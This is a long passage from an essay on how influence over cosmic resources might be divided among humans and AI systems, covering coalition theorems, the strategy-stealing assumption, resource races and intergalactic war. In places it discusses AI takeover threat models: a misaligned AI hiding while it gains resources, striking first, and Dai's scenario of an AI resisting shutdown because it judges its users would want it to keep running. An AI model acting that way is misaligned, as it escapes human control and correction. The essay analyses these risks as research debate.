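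In the same model, higher productivity can make a side less likely to win. If one side is twice as productive as the other and m = 1, it wins only 41% of the time, because it gives up twice as much production for each unit of weapons. This handicap would disappear at maturity if both sides had equal designs.

### More than two parties

With three or more parties, the result also depends on who sides with whom. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved two theorems about this, using what she called unit-sum games. Each of n players chooses an action. A rule converts the actions and some unknown fact about the world into nonnegative shares that add up to one. The game is symmetric if swapping the players swaps their shares, so nobody starts from a better position. Here, each player can stand for one unit of resources. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly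 at random.

The first theorem is that for any number of players and any ε above zero, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition of more than half the players can get an expected share of at least 1 − ε.

To prove it, Taylor has every player choose a number from 1 to k and divides a prize equally among those who chose the most popular number. If a majority picks a number at random and all its members choose it, an outsider has only a 1 in k chance of guessing it. With a thousand numbers, a coalition of 51% of the players can expect at least 99.9% of the prize.

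The second theorem holds for every symmetric unit-sum game. If a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, then for any given policies of the other coalitions it has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

Here the majority wins by copying its opponents. It splits into k − 1 teams, each as large as all the opponents together, and any spare members do as they like. Each team independently copies the opponents' policy. By symmetry, every team expects the same share as the opponents, so the opponents can expect at most 1/k. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applies this idea to the real world.

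A coalition with 99% of the players can therefore secure 99% of the prize. One with 60% can be sure of only half, because the guarantee rises in steps, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. A five-player game shows that no better guarantee is possible. Each player chooses red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar into a pot that the smaller group shares. Two players who work together and choose different colours always come out ahead of the other three. The pair gains three dollars if the other three all choose the same colour, and 50 cents if they split two and one. When the payoffs are converted into shares of a fixed prize, the most the three can secure is half.

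Neither theorem guarantees anything to a minority holder. A large holder can secure roughly its share by imitation, but a small one may get its share, more than its share, or almost nothing, depending on the rules of the game.

Even the majority's guarantee holds only if the majority knows its opponents' policy well enough to copy it. A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, but the proof allows for this, since it doesn't require a secret shared by the whole majority. A bigger difficulty is that real parties have different locations and histories. An opponent's plan to seize the nearest unclaimed star is no use to someone a thousand light-years away, unless there is a sensible way to adapt it to their own location.

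The allies in Taylor's coalitions never turn on one another. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models what happens when they can. In this model, any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else for good. Some of the survivors may then do the same to the rest, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. Once no group wants to eliminate anyone else, the survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power.

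Two parties can almost never rule together, because the stronger one has more than half of their combined power and will get rid of the other. Three can, if none is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could throw out the third, but the stronger of those two would then throw out the weaker, so the weaker one refuses to take part.

Suppose four parties have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest can beat any two of the others, so any group of three that includes it is unstable. The other three have a combined power of 12 and form a stable group, so they eliminate the strongest. It gets nothing despite having 45% of the total power, and the weakest, with 14%, gets a quarter of the prize. If the powers are instead 2, 4, 7 and 10, the only stable group of three excludes the weakest party, and the strongest gets 48% of the prize.

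In the first case, the strongest party would do better if it destroyed most of its own weapons. If it cut its power from 10 to 4.5, it could form a stable group with the parties that have 3 and 4, and would get 39% of the prize. It could also keep all 10 units and make a binding promise not to betray the party with 3. Together they would have a clear majority, and the weaker party would refuse to join only because it expected betrayal. If mature minds could make such promises, for instance by letting others inspect their code, being strong would be much less dangerous.

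Parliaments provide some evidence of proportional division. Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies finding that parties in a governing coalition receive cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their seats. But parties outside the coalition usually receive none, however many seats they have.

In Christiano's example, the humans' 99% may be split among several blocs. If three human blocs have 30, 33 and 36 units and the AI has 1, the blocs can form a stable group without the AI and will eliminate it. If two human blocs have 49.3 and 49.7 units, the AI survives and gets its 1%, because the smaller bloc needs it as protection against the larger one.

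## Whether values change how much influence resources bring

The majority in Taylor's second theorem secures its share by copying its opponents, and in her games a copied move earns the copier the same prize. Outside those games, the copier may want something different from what its opponents want. A plan for filling the universe with paperclips isn't obviously useful to people who want to fill it with happy families, even if they have just as much energy. The proportionality view depends on such plans carrying over, because it bases a party's influence on its resources, regardless of what the party wants them for.

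If some goals did let the same resources bring more influence, the effect would be the same as a lasting gap in design. A modest advantage could decide a contest between near equals, but the AI in Christiano's example would need to be 99 times as effective as humans to have half the influence.

### One plan for many goals

The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof in game theory, and Hex is the classic example. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a token anywhere, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. An extra token never hurts in Hex, so the first player would always win too. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof shows only that whatever is open to one player is open to the other. Christiano uses "stealing" in the same sense, which doesn't require watching an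 opponent and imitating their moves.

Christiano reasons that the long run depends on which outcomes are possible and how much weight each party's preferences carry. People alive now can hardly change what is possible, because that depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Settling space sooner would let them reach a little more of it, but their choices shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. So unless they cause extinction, they mainly change the weights.

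The usual way to gain influence is to gather resources, and the methods are much the same whatever the resources are for. An AI that works for humans can make exactly the same investments as a rival that wants to make paperclips, and give the profits to humans instead.

Other plans are harder to copy. Someone might gain influence by working only with people who share their values. A majority can copy a minority that does this, but a minority can't copy a majority, because it has fewer people to work with. A parliament might also have obscure rules that let one faction win by a manoeuvre no other faction can use. The other factions might then have to set up a different parliament.

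Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He concludes that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, as long as people keep the failures in mind. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, because it can stop the minority instead. Some readers found the list of failures more convincing than his conclusion, and one reviewer on LessWrong thought the essay had shown the assumption to be mostly false.

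One of the eleven possible failures is that civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, and our choices could also influence whoever runs them. Christiano finds this strange but sees no particular reason why it would favour some goals over others, so it hardly counts as a failure.

### AI systems that don't serve their owners

Christiano thinks the most important failure is that humans may be able to build very capable AI systems without being able to choose their goals. If every smart AI ended up with the goal of making paperclips, building one would be an excellent plan for people who wanted paperclips and disastrous for everyone else.

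Humans might be able to make AI systems pursue their goals only by making the systems less effective, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. If human-controlled AI systems got half as much from each unit of resources as a rival did, humans with 99% of the resources would still have 98% of the influence. If they got a tenth as much, humans would have 91%. So humans with a large majority of resources can keep most of the influence despite a heavy tax. But if humans can't make AI systems serve them at all, any resources they entrust to one add to the influence of a system that doesn't share their goals, and their 99% may give them no influence. Humans will face this problem well before technological maturity, and by then they will have either solved it or lost control of their resources.

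Institutions could cause a similar problem. Christiano worries that large groups may be more effective when they pursue goals that are easy to measure, so society could end up serving a generalised version of its short-term metrics. He thinks this is less dangerous because institutions are weak compared with the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees might be much smarter than any one person, but most of its influence goes into wages and dividends, which people then spend as they like.

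### Saving and spending

Suppose the AI devotes everything it has to the long-run future, while humans devote a tenth of their resources to it and use the rest to live well. The AI puts in 1 unit and the humans put in 9.9, so the AI's share is

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9.2%.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. The humans' 9.9 units can do whatever the AI's single unit does, so the two sides' shares of long-run influence should then stay roughly constant. He is right if humans set their tenth aside once and leave it alone. If they keep drawing on it, they will fall further behind every year.

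He also suggests that a majority could undo the advantage by taxing savers. But to bring the AI back down to 1%, humans would have to take about 90% of what it saved, the same fraction that they spend themselves.

The size of the loss also depends on when people spend. Today most people need most of their income to live. But if everyone alive had an equal share of the Sun's output, a person who saved a tenth of their share would still have to use more than two thousand times as much power as all of humanity uses now. Few people could use that much without trying to. The spending gap is therefore most dangerous early on, when resources are scarce and how everything else will be divided is still undecided.

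Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, objected in the discussion of the essay that calling the advantage one-time was too glib. He argued that people might conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long run, in which case they would have lost about 8% of the universe through a mistake the AI would not have made.

Some people also refuse to lie or exploit anyone to get resources, so a rival without scruples could overtake them. Christiano thinks strong preferences about how to get resources probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects them to matter little in practice, because he thinks most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources.

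### Holders that others can harm or persuade

Humans need food, air and a livable climate, and an AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't. It could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck ecosystems, and humans couldn't threaten it in the same way. Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so the asymmetry might also favor humans.

He thinks the underlying difficulty is that "do what this human wants" is a short description of a goal only while the human is around to consult. A paperclip maximiser can pursue its goal without consulting anyone, but an AI that serves a person has to keep that person alive and sane enough to give instructions. In an emergency it could put people into cold storage and revive them later, which he thinks would work but most people would hate.

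A rival could also change what the person wants. If an AI takes its goals from whatever Paul wants, anyone who can manipulate Paul can redirect everything the AI controls. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only under strict controls, but many people would rather accept the risk than give up other people's company.

Persuasion can favour some goals even if nobody is attacking anyone. It may be easier to convince people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to pursue a subtler goal. Supporters of the simple goal can then spread it by argument in a way that supporters of the subtle one can't.

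Values also change from one generation to the next, which Christiano considers the most obvious way the assumption has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future had almost no way to make people in the twenty-first century respect them. Christiano worries about this perhaps a tenth as much as about other changes in values, because he sees his own values as the result of many generational handovers. He also expects these handovers to become optional once machines make most decisions.

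A mature civilisation could make its members much harder to kill by moving their minds onto sturdier hardware or keeping copies. Persuasion is harder to guard against. Under the assumption, resources bring flexible influence, but others can still persuade a holder who hasn't decided how to use it. They can't persuade a paperclip maximiser in this way, because it has already decided.

### Threats, gambles and pacts

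Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The 99% can't copy this threat, since they would be threatening to destroy a world that is almost entirely theirs.

Whether the threat works depends on how likely the majority thinks the minority is to carry it out. If that probability is q, the majority can expect 99(1 − q) percent of the world by refusing and 50% by giving in. Refusing is better unless q is above about 49.5%, so the minority would have to be very convincing. If the minority asks for only 10%, giving in is better whenever q is above about 9%, which is plausible because the minority has only 1% to lose.

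The majority could refuse all threats as a policy, and a minority that knew this would have no reason to make any. Mature minds might be able to prove that they held such a policy, but a minority could also prove that it was bound to carry out its threat. It isn't clear who would commit first. Christiano has no strong view about how serious this is, though he could imagine it being "a big deal". The threat also depends on a small party being able to destroy everything, which physics may not allow.

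A party can lose this way even if nobody makes a threat. In a small game from the LessWrong discussion, player A values its own victory at 3, a victory for B at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing the disaster. If A passes, B gets the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

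If the choice reached B, B would press, because pressing would be worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and passing 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. So A surrenders at once and B gets everything, although both had the same button and A moved first. A loses because it would rather see B win than risk disaster, and B doesn't feel the same way about A. Taylor's theorems don't cover this game, because they require shares that always add up to the same total.

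Similarly, some parties might not mind if the world ended, so they could use productive but dangerous technologies that careful parties avoid. Small parties also have more reason to take such risks. Suppose a technology adds one percentage point to its user's share but has a 10% chance of destroying everything. If parties care only about their own expected share, one with 1% will use the technology because its expected share rises to 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%, while one with 99% won't because its expected share falls to 90%. Christiano thinks recklessness is a minor problem because he expects deliberate attempts to kill everyone to be more dangerous than accidents, though he says this depends on the technology.

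The last of these failures is that some parties may cooperate more easily than others. AI systems that can write down their goals precisely could agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together. Humans, who mostly can't say exactly what they want, would have to share power through committees and contracts. An AI coalition with 1% of the resources might then be very efficient, while humans with the other 99% failed to form 99 equally efficient coalitions.

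Christiano answers that people can pool resources without first agreeing on how to use them. They can divide up what a joint project produces, or let members vote to block certain uses. They can also hold a lottery in which, for example, a hundred people each put in one unit and a single winner directs all hundred. Each person's expected influence is still one unit, and the pool can act on a larger scale. People would have to trust one another not to do something terrible after winning, so lotteries work best among those with fairly similar values. How much pooling matters also depends on how much coalitions gain from being larger. The gain would be large if, for example, civilisations used black holes as memory.

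### Plans that humans can't follow

Dai had a more basic objection to the assumption. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or switch them off. An AI that defers to its user's judgement is limited by the user's mistakes, while a rival that answers to nobody can plan as well as its intelligence allows. The best plans for gaining influence may be too complicated for any human to recognise as good, in which case the deferential AI couldn't use them.

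Christiano replied that he imagined the user telling the AI to acquire influence that they could use later and to make sure that they stayed in control of it, rather than giving instructions like "start a car company". The AI wouldn't have to watch its rival, because it would run whatever search the rival had used to find its plan, looking for resources that are useful for many goals. If the user thought that a rival's resources would turn out to be more valuable, an AI that served the user well would go after the same ones.

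Dai answered with an analogy to chess. Someone playing a superhuman program can see that it is getting the better position, but not how to respond. They can only keep up by handing every move to a program of their own that plays to win. Christiano's proposal comes close to doing that, because his AI acts on what its users would want if they thought it through, which may differ from what they say now. Dai pointed out that such an AI might conclude that its users would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and so resist when they tried to switch it off. Christiano accepted that people's considered wishes might not favour corrigibility, but said that people might want to enforce it anyway as a safeguard.

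The reply seems to show that a plan as good as the rival's exists, but humans would have to trust an AI whose plans they couldn't check. This is harder than trusting a chess program, because anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, whereas people might not find out for centuries whether they controlled the influence their AI had gathered. Insisting on checking every plan would put them at a disadvantage, known as an alignment tax. A party with 99% of the resources could withstand a large one, but a party with 55% couldn't.

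Another commenter compared the situation to a duel between two equally quick cowboys, where the winning strategy is to shoot first. Learning this after the other man has fired doesn't help. The example doesn't strictly contradict the assumption, which requires only that both sides had an equally good plan available at the start, and the majority could also have struck first. But it would have had to know that it had a rival, and an AI with 1% of the resources would have a strong reason to hide.

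### Races that good values lose

In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith supposes that people can make AI systems pursue whatever goals they choose, and asks whether good goals would still lose to bad ones. He criticizes writers on the subject for often treating two problems as one.

Some races are bad for everybody in them. Two countries that fear each other build huge arsenals, though both would rather have small ones and spend the savings on something else. Settlers who burn up resources to reach new territory first are in the same position. Everyone in such a race would welcome an agreement to slow down, so the solution is to make one they can trust. This may be very hard, but better technology might help them make reliable promises.

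In other races, good values lose to a competitor who is happy with how the race is going. Carlsmith's example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. When locusts arrive in a galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser wants the galaxy for paperclips, so it would avoid doing this if it could, and would gladly sign a treaty against it. A locust would have no reason to sign, and because it also likes building weapons, it would have no interest in arms control either.

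Carlsmith mentions several milder disadvantages that good values might have. The most effective methods might involve a great deal of suffering or tyranny. Some parties might not care whether their successors share their values, and would save the resources needed to make sure. Others might not ask whether what they were doing was wrong. Liberal societies have done well against their rivals so far, but he thinks a century or so of evidence is too little to show which political arrangements compete best in the long run.

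He also concedes that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can search all possible values for ones that beat his own. No value system could be expected to pass that test, and nobody has to build an agent like the locust. He still thinks there is pressure toward locust-like values, since agents that come to want power for its own sake may do slightly better than those that want it for something else, and the advantage could build up over time.

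A comment on the talk distinguishes two meanings of "values", which helps to explain why people disagree so much about this. Values can be goals that have nothing to do with an agent's survival, such as making paperclips or maximising happiness. Agents with such goals can behave identically until they use the resources they have gathered. This is the strategy-stealing assumption. Values can also be the habits by which a creature or a culture survives and spreads. These values are strategies, so some will work better than others.

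Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require constraining competition a good deal, at least to keep locusts from arising or growing powerful. This alarms him, because a government able to forbid certain values everywhere and forever could easily become a tyranny, or stop all further learning and change. He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with that kind of intelligence. But they would still have wars, and he thinks the outcome could be terrible.

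### Locusts and easy defence

Another commenter on the talk puts the chance that space is defence-dominant at about 80%, and infers that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. If whoever reaches a star first can hold it with few resources, locusts can't take it from them later, however ruthless they are.

This is a good reply for resources that somebody already holds. It is weaker for galaxies that nobody has reached, which is where the locusts are supposed to have an advantage. A ship travelling close to the speed of light takes about a billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away, and a ship 1% faster arrives about 10 million years sooner. If the locusts got there first, they would have plenty of time to build defences, and easy defence would then protect them from everyone else.

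The reply therefore also holds only if burning resources adds very little speed. The commenter believes this, because a party could send huge numbers of probes at nearly the maximum speed using a tiny fraction of its resources. If that is right, a patient party can launch as fast as a locust and still keep its galaxy. But the same commenter lists a rush to launch probes as one way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, because it would penalise parties that wanted to think first.

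### Whether competition produces decent values

Carlsmith assumes that competition tends to erode good values unless something protects them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that human values came from competition. People who cooperate can beat people who don't, so evolution gave humans affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Many other animals have something similar. He expects a society of many AI systems to develop its own versions for the same reasons.

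He also doubts that competition ends with one ruthless type taking over. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet many species coexist. When one species spreads, the others gain more by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. If the same happened among civilisations, locusts would face more neighbours well equipped to fight them as they became more common.

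But cooperation is worthwhile only under certain conditions. Among those Millidge lists, agents need roughly equal power, so that groups can restrain any individual, and they have to meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. In the standard illustration, two partners get 3 each whenever they cooperate. A player who cheats gets 5 once, and after that the two distrust each other and get 1 each time. If w is the chance that they will meet again after each round, always cooperating is worth 3 / (1 − w) and cheating is worth 5 + w / (1 − w), so cooperation is at least as good whenever w is one half or more.

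Minds also need to be too limited to calculate the best move in every situation. Millidge thinks that rules like "don't steal" are shortcuts, which people follow because working out when theft would benefit them is too hard. A mind with a star's worth of computation might not need the shortcut. It could still cooperate nearly all the time, but only because it had calculated that cheating wouldn't benefit it, and it would cheat when that changed. Such a mind might treat an AI with 1% of the resources fairly only for as long as that AI could offer something in return, and the same goes for humans if they hold the 1%.

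Two mature civilisations that share a border for billions of years have good reason to behave well, because they will deal with each other repeatedly. Civilisations racing for an unclaimed galaxy have less reason to, because the race happens only once.

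## How shares shift while resources are still being claimed

Nearly everything in the universe is still unclaimed, so who ends up with it may depend less on what the parties hold today than on how fast they add to it. In Christiano's example the AI starts with 1 unit and humans with 99. Suppose the AI's holdings grow by 20% a year and the humans' by 10%. The humans' lead then shrinks by a factor of 1.2/1.1 every year, and the two sides draw level after

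t = ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 53 years.

After another 53 years the humans have 1%.

An AI can increase its share of resources without having better technology than humans. If both own the same kind of machines, which return 20% a year, an AI that reinvests everything grows its holdings by 20% a year, while humans who consume half their income grow theirs by 10%.

Growth can continue only while unclaimed resources remain. By the time the two sides have equal shares, they hold about 300 times as much as they started with. The table shows where the AI's share would stop if the available resources were smaller or larger than that.

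| Available resources, as a multiple of what both sides hold at the start | Years until the two sides have claimed everything | AI's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 7% |
| 100 | 44 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 61 | 67% |
| 30 trillion | 195 | 99.9996% |

The last row corresponds roughly to the room for growth in the solar system. According to Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off some 30 trillion times as much. Once the two sides have claimed all of the Sun's output, the AI can gain only what the humans sell, give up or lose.

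To close a gap of 99 to 1, the smaller party must double in size between six and seven times while the larger one stands still. Forethought notes that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and at that pace the smaller party would need a head start of about 200 years. Forethought considers it plausible that labour and equipment could double in weeks with the best possible technology. Software minds are easy to copy, so the slow part would be building the machines they work with. If factories could build copies of themselves every month, a head start of seven months would be enough.

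*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes machines that take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use a tenth of the power to launch material into space. Turning that material into working collectors takes five years, and the collectors then power more mining. The machines use up Mercury in 31 years, removing most of it in the last four. On the same assumptions, a rival that started with a hundred times as many panels would finish only about five years sooner.

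### Outgrowing the rest of the world

If every country grows at the same steady rate, their shares never change. Forethought argues that this could end once AI systems and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would get faster as the economy got bigger. The post models this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

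where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Take two countries that don't trade, with outputs of 60 and 40. The larger one's output heads towards infinity as t approaches 1/(60k), and by then the smaller one has reached 120. It has tripled its output, yet its share of the total has fallen almost to nothing. A real economy would run into physical limits first, but the gap could be huge before it did.

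Countries that trade freely with each other grow roughly as one economy, so the United States, with about 25% of world output, couldn't outgrow a bloc of all the others. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Forethought thinks AI could give a country that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

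Leaving the world market would still hurt, because no country makes everything its industry needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on production steps in many countries. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. If output then doubled every few months, the leading country would recover quickly, and it could threaten a break to get better terms of trade.

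The post reaches a much less certain conclusion about technology spreading to rivals. Copying an invention is easier than making it, which is why Japan and China could grow faster than the United States while they were catching up. A leader that wanted to prevent this would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI systems would earn the most by directing them. If such a system taught German workers to build robots in German factories, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. It thinks a small group that had seized power might make that effort, as might a group of allies by extending today's export controls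 on AI chips.

Even a single company might come to own more productive capital than the rest of the world. A Forethought post estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month for nine months would have $512 trillion. The post calls this unlikely because, soon after AI matches human workers, equipment would probably take about a year to double. A later note calls the scenario more plausible because the company's AI might be far better than human workers by the time the company started to build.

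The proportionality view also implies that technology will spread, because its first premise is that everyone ends up with equally good designs. A country that was rich only because it was ahead would lose its lead when the others caught up. Forethought's second argument is that such a country could stay ahead by claiming resources in space before that happens. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so nearly all of it is still unclaimed. Suppose a country has 90% of world output thanks to a temporary lead and uses that output to claim 90% of the solar system. When its rivals have learned everything it knows, they will still have only a tenth of the energy.

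In that example, the country claims space in proportion to its output, which makes its lead permanent but no larger. It would gain more if being first let it take nearly everything. The post leaves open whether being first in space would allow that, and other countries might intervene if they expected this to happen.

### How much is within reach

Far more resources lie beyond the Sun than in it, but the amount within reach is also limited. Space is expanding, and under the standard model of cosmology the expansion is accelerating, so light leaving Earth now would never reach galaxies that are far enough away. Ord calculates that it could still reach those now within 16.5 billion light-years, which is about 20 billion galaxies, or less than 5% of those in the observable universe. He warns that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model, and that these limits might not hold if the expansion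 stopped accelerating.

A ship that keeps up a fixed fraction of the speed of light gets that fraction of the distance. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, ships travelling at 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's counts are lower than Ord's:

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million |
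| 80% | 762 million |
| 99% | 4.1 billion |

They count only bright galaxies, and their probes coast all the way, so the expansion of space gradually slows them. Ord's ships maintain their speed, for instance by stopping at galaxies along the way and accelerating again. At half the speed of light, stopping roughly doubles the range and so puts about eight times as many galaxies within reach.

### Delay, and who arrives first

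Ord calculates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion of its volume every year, so a civilisation loses the chance to reach roughly three galaxies for each year it waits before setting off.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own Local Group would still be within reach. A 50-year delay would lose about one part in a hundred million of the galaxies reachable today, which supports Christiano's view that a few decades hardly matter. Ord points out that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves what a civilisation does in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

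This assumes humanity has no rivals. If two rivals launch from the same solar system at the same speed, one ten years after the other, the later one arrives ten years late everywhere. The delay barely reduces the total resources within reach, but if whoever lands first owns the place, the later rival gets nothing.

Sandberg and colleagues make a similar point about alien civilisations, arguing that early ones have a far greater chance of settling the universe and pre-empting later ones. A head start must be millions of years long to matter much at that scale. If two civilisations start a billion light-years apart and expand at nearly the speed of light, a ten-year delay moves the border between them by only about five light-years. Short head starts matter most between parties that start in the same place, as humans and their AI systems do.

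It is also worth waiting for faster ships. A ship that leaves ten years late but flies 1% faster overtakes the earlier one after about a thousand years, long before either leaves the Milky Way. Even a ship only one part in 100,000 faster gets ahead within about a million years, before they reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. An early launch therefore wins distant galaxies only if nobody later builds a faster ship. At technological maturity, nobody can do that without using more energy per ship.

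Initial resource shares seem to matter surprisingly little. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate in "Eternity in Six Hours" that the Sun supplies enough energy in six hours to send two fusion-powered probes to each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of light speed. A party with 1% of the Sun's output would need 25 days. If whoever reaches a galaxy first owns it, an AI with that 1% could claim all of them by starting its launches a month before humans did, unless humans used their larger share to send faster probes.

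### Hanson's wildfire

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what settlers would do if they raced like this for many generations. In his model they land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. A colony with total resources R can launch

N = (R − F) / C

seeds, where F is the cost of the launching equipment and C the cost of each seed. If only one seed in A survives the journey, the colony can expect N/A daughter colonies.

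Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonies have varied aims and act independently, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before landing on it. He also assumes that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine which colonies are at the front.

Under these conditions N/A falls to one at the leading edge, so each colony has on average a single surviving daughter. For example, if one seed in a thousand survives, a colony that waits until it can make a million seeds gets a thousand daughters. A colony that launches as soon as it can make a thousand seeds gets only one, but that daughter sets off earlier. The second lineage pulls ahead, and after enough generations the front consists of lineages like it, which use nearly all their growth to make seeds that die.

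The model also predicts that colonies will put far more resources into making seeds tougher. If the danger is the same on every stretch of the journey and one seed in a trillion survives, halving the danger changes the survival rate to its square root, one in a million. A colony would therefore use up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

The settlers don't use up everything, because they have no interest in resources that are slow to yield a return. Even those who fall behind would rather catch up than stay and build something lasting. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks almost untouched. He was partly trying to explain why we see so much unused matter and starlight. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding material blocked less than 1% of the light from each.

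In Hanson's 2008 chapter, temperament decides who ends up with the resources. *The Great Filter* likewise argues that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate will "become outnumbered by others".

Hanson lists several things he left out, including property rights, cooperation between colonies, and slower settlers who follow the first wave. The slower settlers could use the trunks but would reach distant places late, and he notes that a wave moving at less than 79% of the first one's speed would cover less than half the volume. In the 2008 chapter he says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

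### How much a race would waste

One critic of the strategy-stealing assumption uses a small model to show how competing for resources can waste them. Two parties each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and each wins a share of it equal to its share of the total spending. Each does best by spending half of what it has. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with three quarters of a galaxy each. If they had agreed not to race, they could have had a whole galaxy each.

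The parties waste more as the prize grows. If there are two or more new galaxies to win, both spend everything they have. With starting shares of 1% and 99%, both do so once the prize is more than a hundred times what they hold. They then win 1% and 99% of it, so their shares stay the same, but they have used up everything they began with.

The model assumes that using more resources always helps, which is false if probes that use little energy already fly at nearly the top speed. By a rough calculation from Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, sending their antimatter probes to 4.1 billion galaxies at 99% of light speed takes a little over two hours of the Sun's output. At 99.9%, each probe takes about 27 times as much energy, largely because it needs more fuel to stop.

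Dust is a bigger problem. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Faster probes are vulnerable to smaller grains, which are more common. Under the paper's dust assumptions, an unshielded probe's chance of reaching the most distant galaxies falls from about one in 31 at 99% to one in 17,000 at 99.9%. Launching enough probes would take about three years of the Sun's output at 99.9% and roughly a billion years of it at 99.99%. A race between unshielded probes therefore takes relatively little energy up to a certain speed and a prohibitive amount soon after. Good shielding would raise that speed, but each extra nine in the speed would still multiply the energy by about 25.

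Even a ruinous race might waste only a small share of the available resources. If a party burned the entire Milky Way to win the other 20 billion galaxies, it would lose one part in 20 billion of the total. The loss becomes serious only if settlers do the same at every stop. *Space races* identifies this repeated burning as the main difference between Hanson's model and long-range settlement. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection can act over many generations. Probes that fly straight to their targets use limited resources and need few generations. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations would be enough to reach every star.

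If direct flights work, Hanson's result looks less likely but still possible. *Space races* adds that the direct-flight plan wasn't designed for speed, and that competition among the settlers might make them choose other strategies. Refuelling stops also let ships reach more galaxies, and the settlers could burn resources at each stop.

Parties can compete for galaxies only for a limited time. Ships moving at the speed of light could reach half of the available galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. Ord calculates that about 150 billion years from now, each group of galaxies will be so far from its neighbours that nothing can cross between them. After that, no party will be able to claim another group or take one from a rival.

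## Whether holders can keep what they have

Until then, a party that has claimed a galaxy could still lose it to a neighbour. Premise 4 is that this seldom happens. Beren Millidge has described in detail how such a war might go, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explained Millidge's argument in a 2026 video.

Millidge imagines two technologically mature civilisations, each using the energy of every star in its galaxy. He puts them as far apart as the Milky Way and Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years, which is close for galaxies and so helps the attacker. Nothing in his scenario travels faster than light. He thinks only lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets could matter in such a war.

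### Lasers

A galaxy's owner could turn starlight into laser beams and aim them all at one target. The space between galaxies is so empty that the beams would lose almost nothing on the way. Millidge supposes a combined power of 10³⁵ watts, about what 260 million Suns give off. Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules, which a direct hit would deliver in about two milliseconds. Wiblin says a few microseconds, which is hundreds of times too short. Nobody on Earth would get a warning, because the first light to reach them would be the beam.

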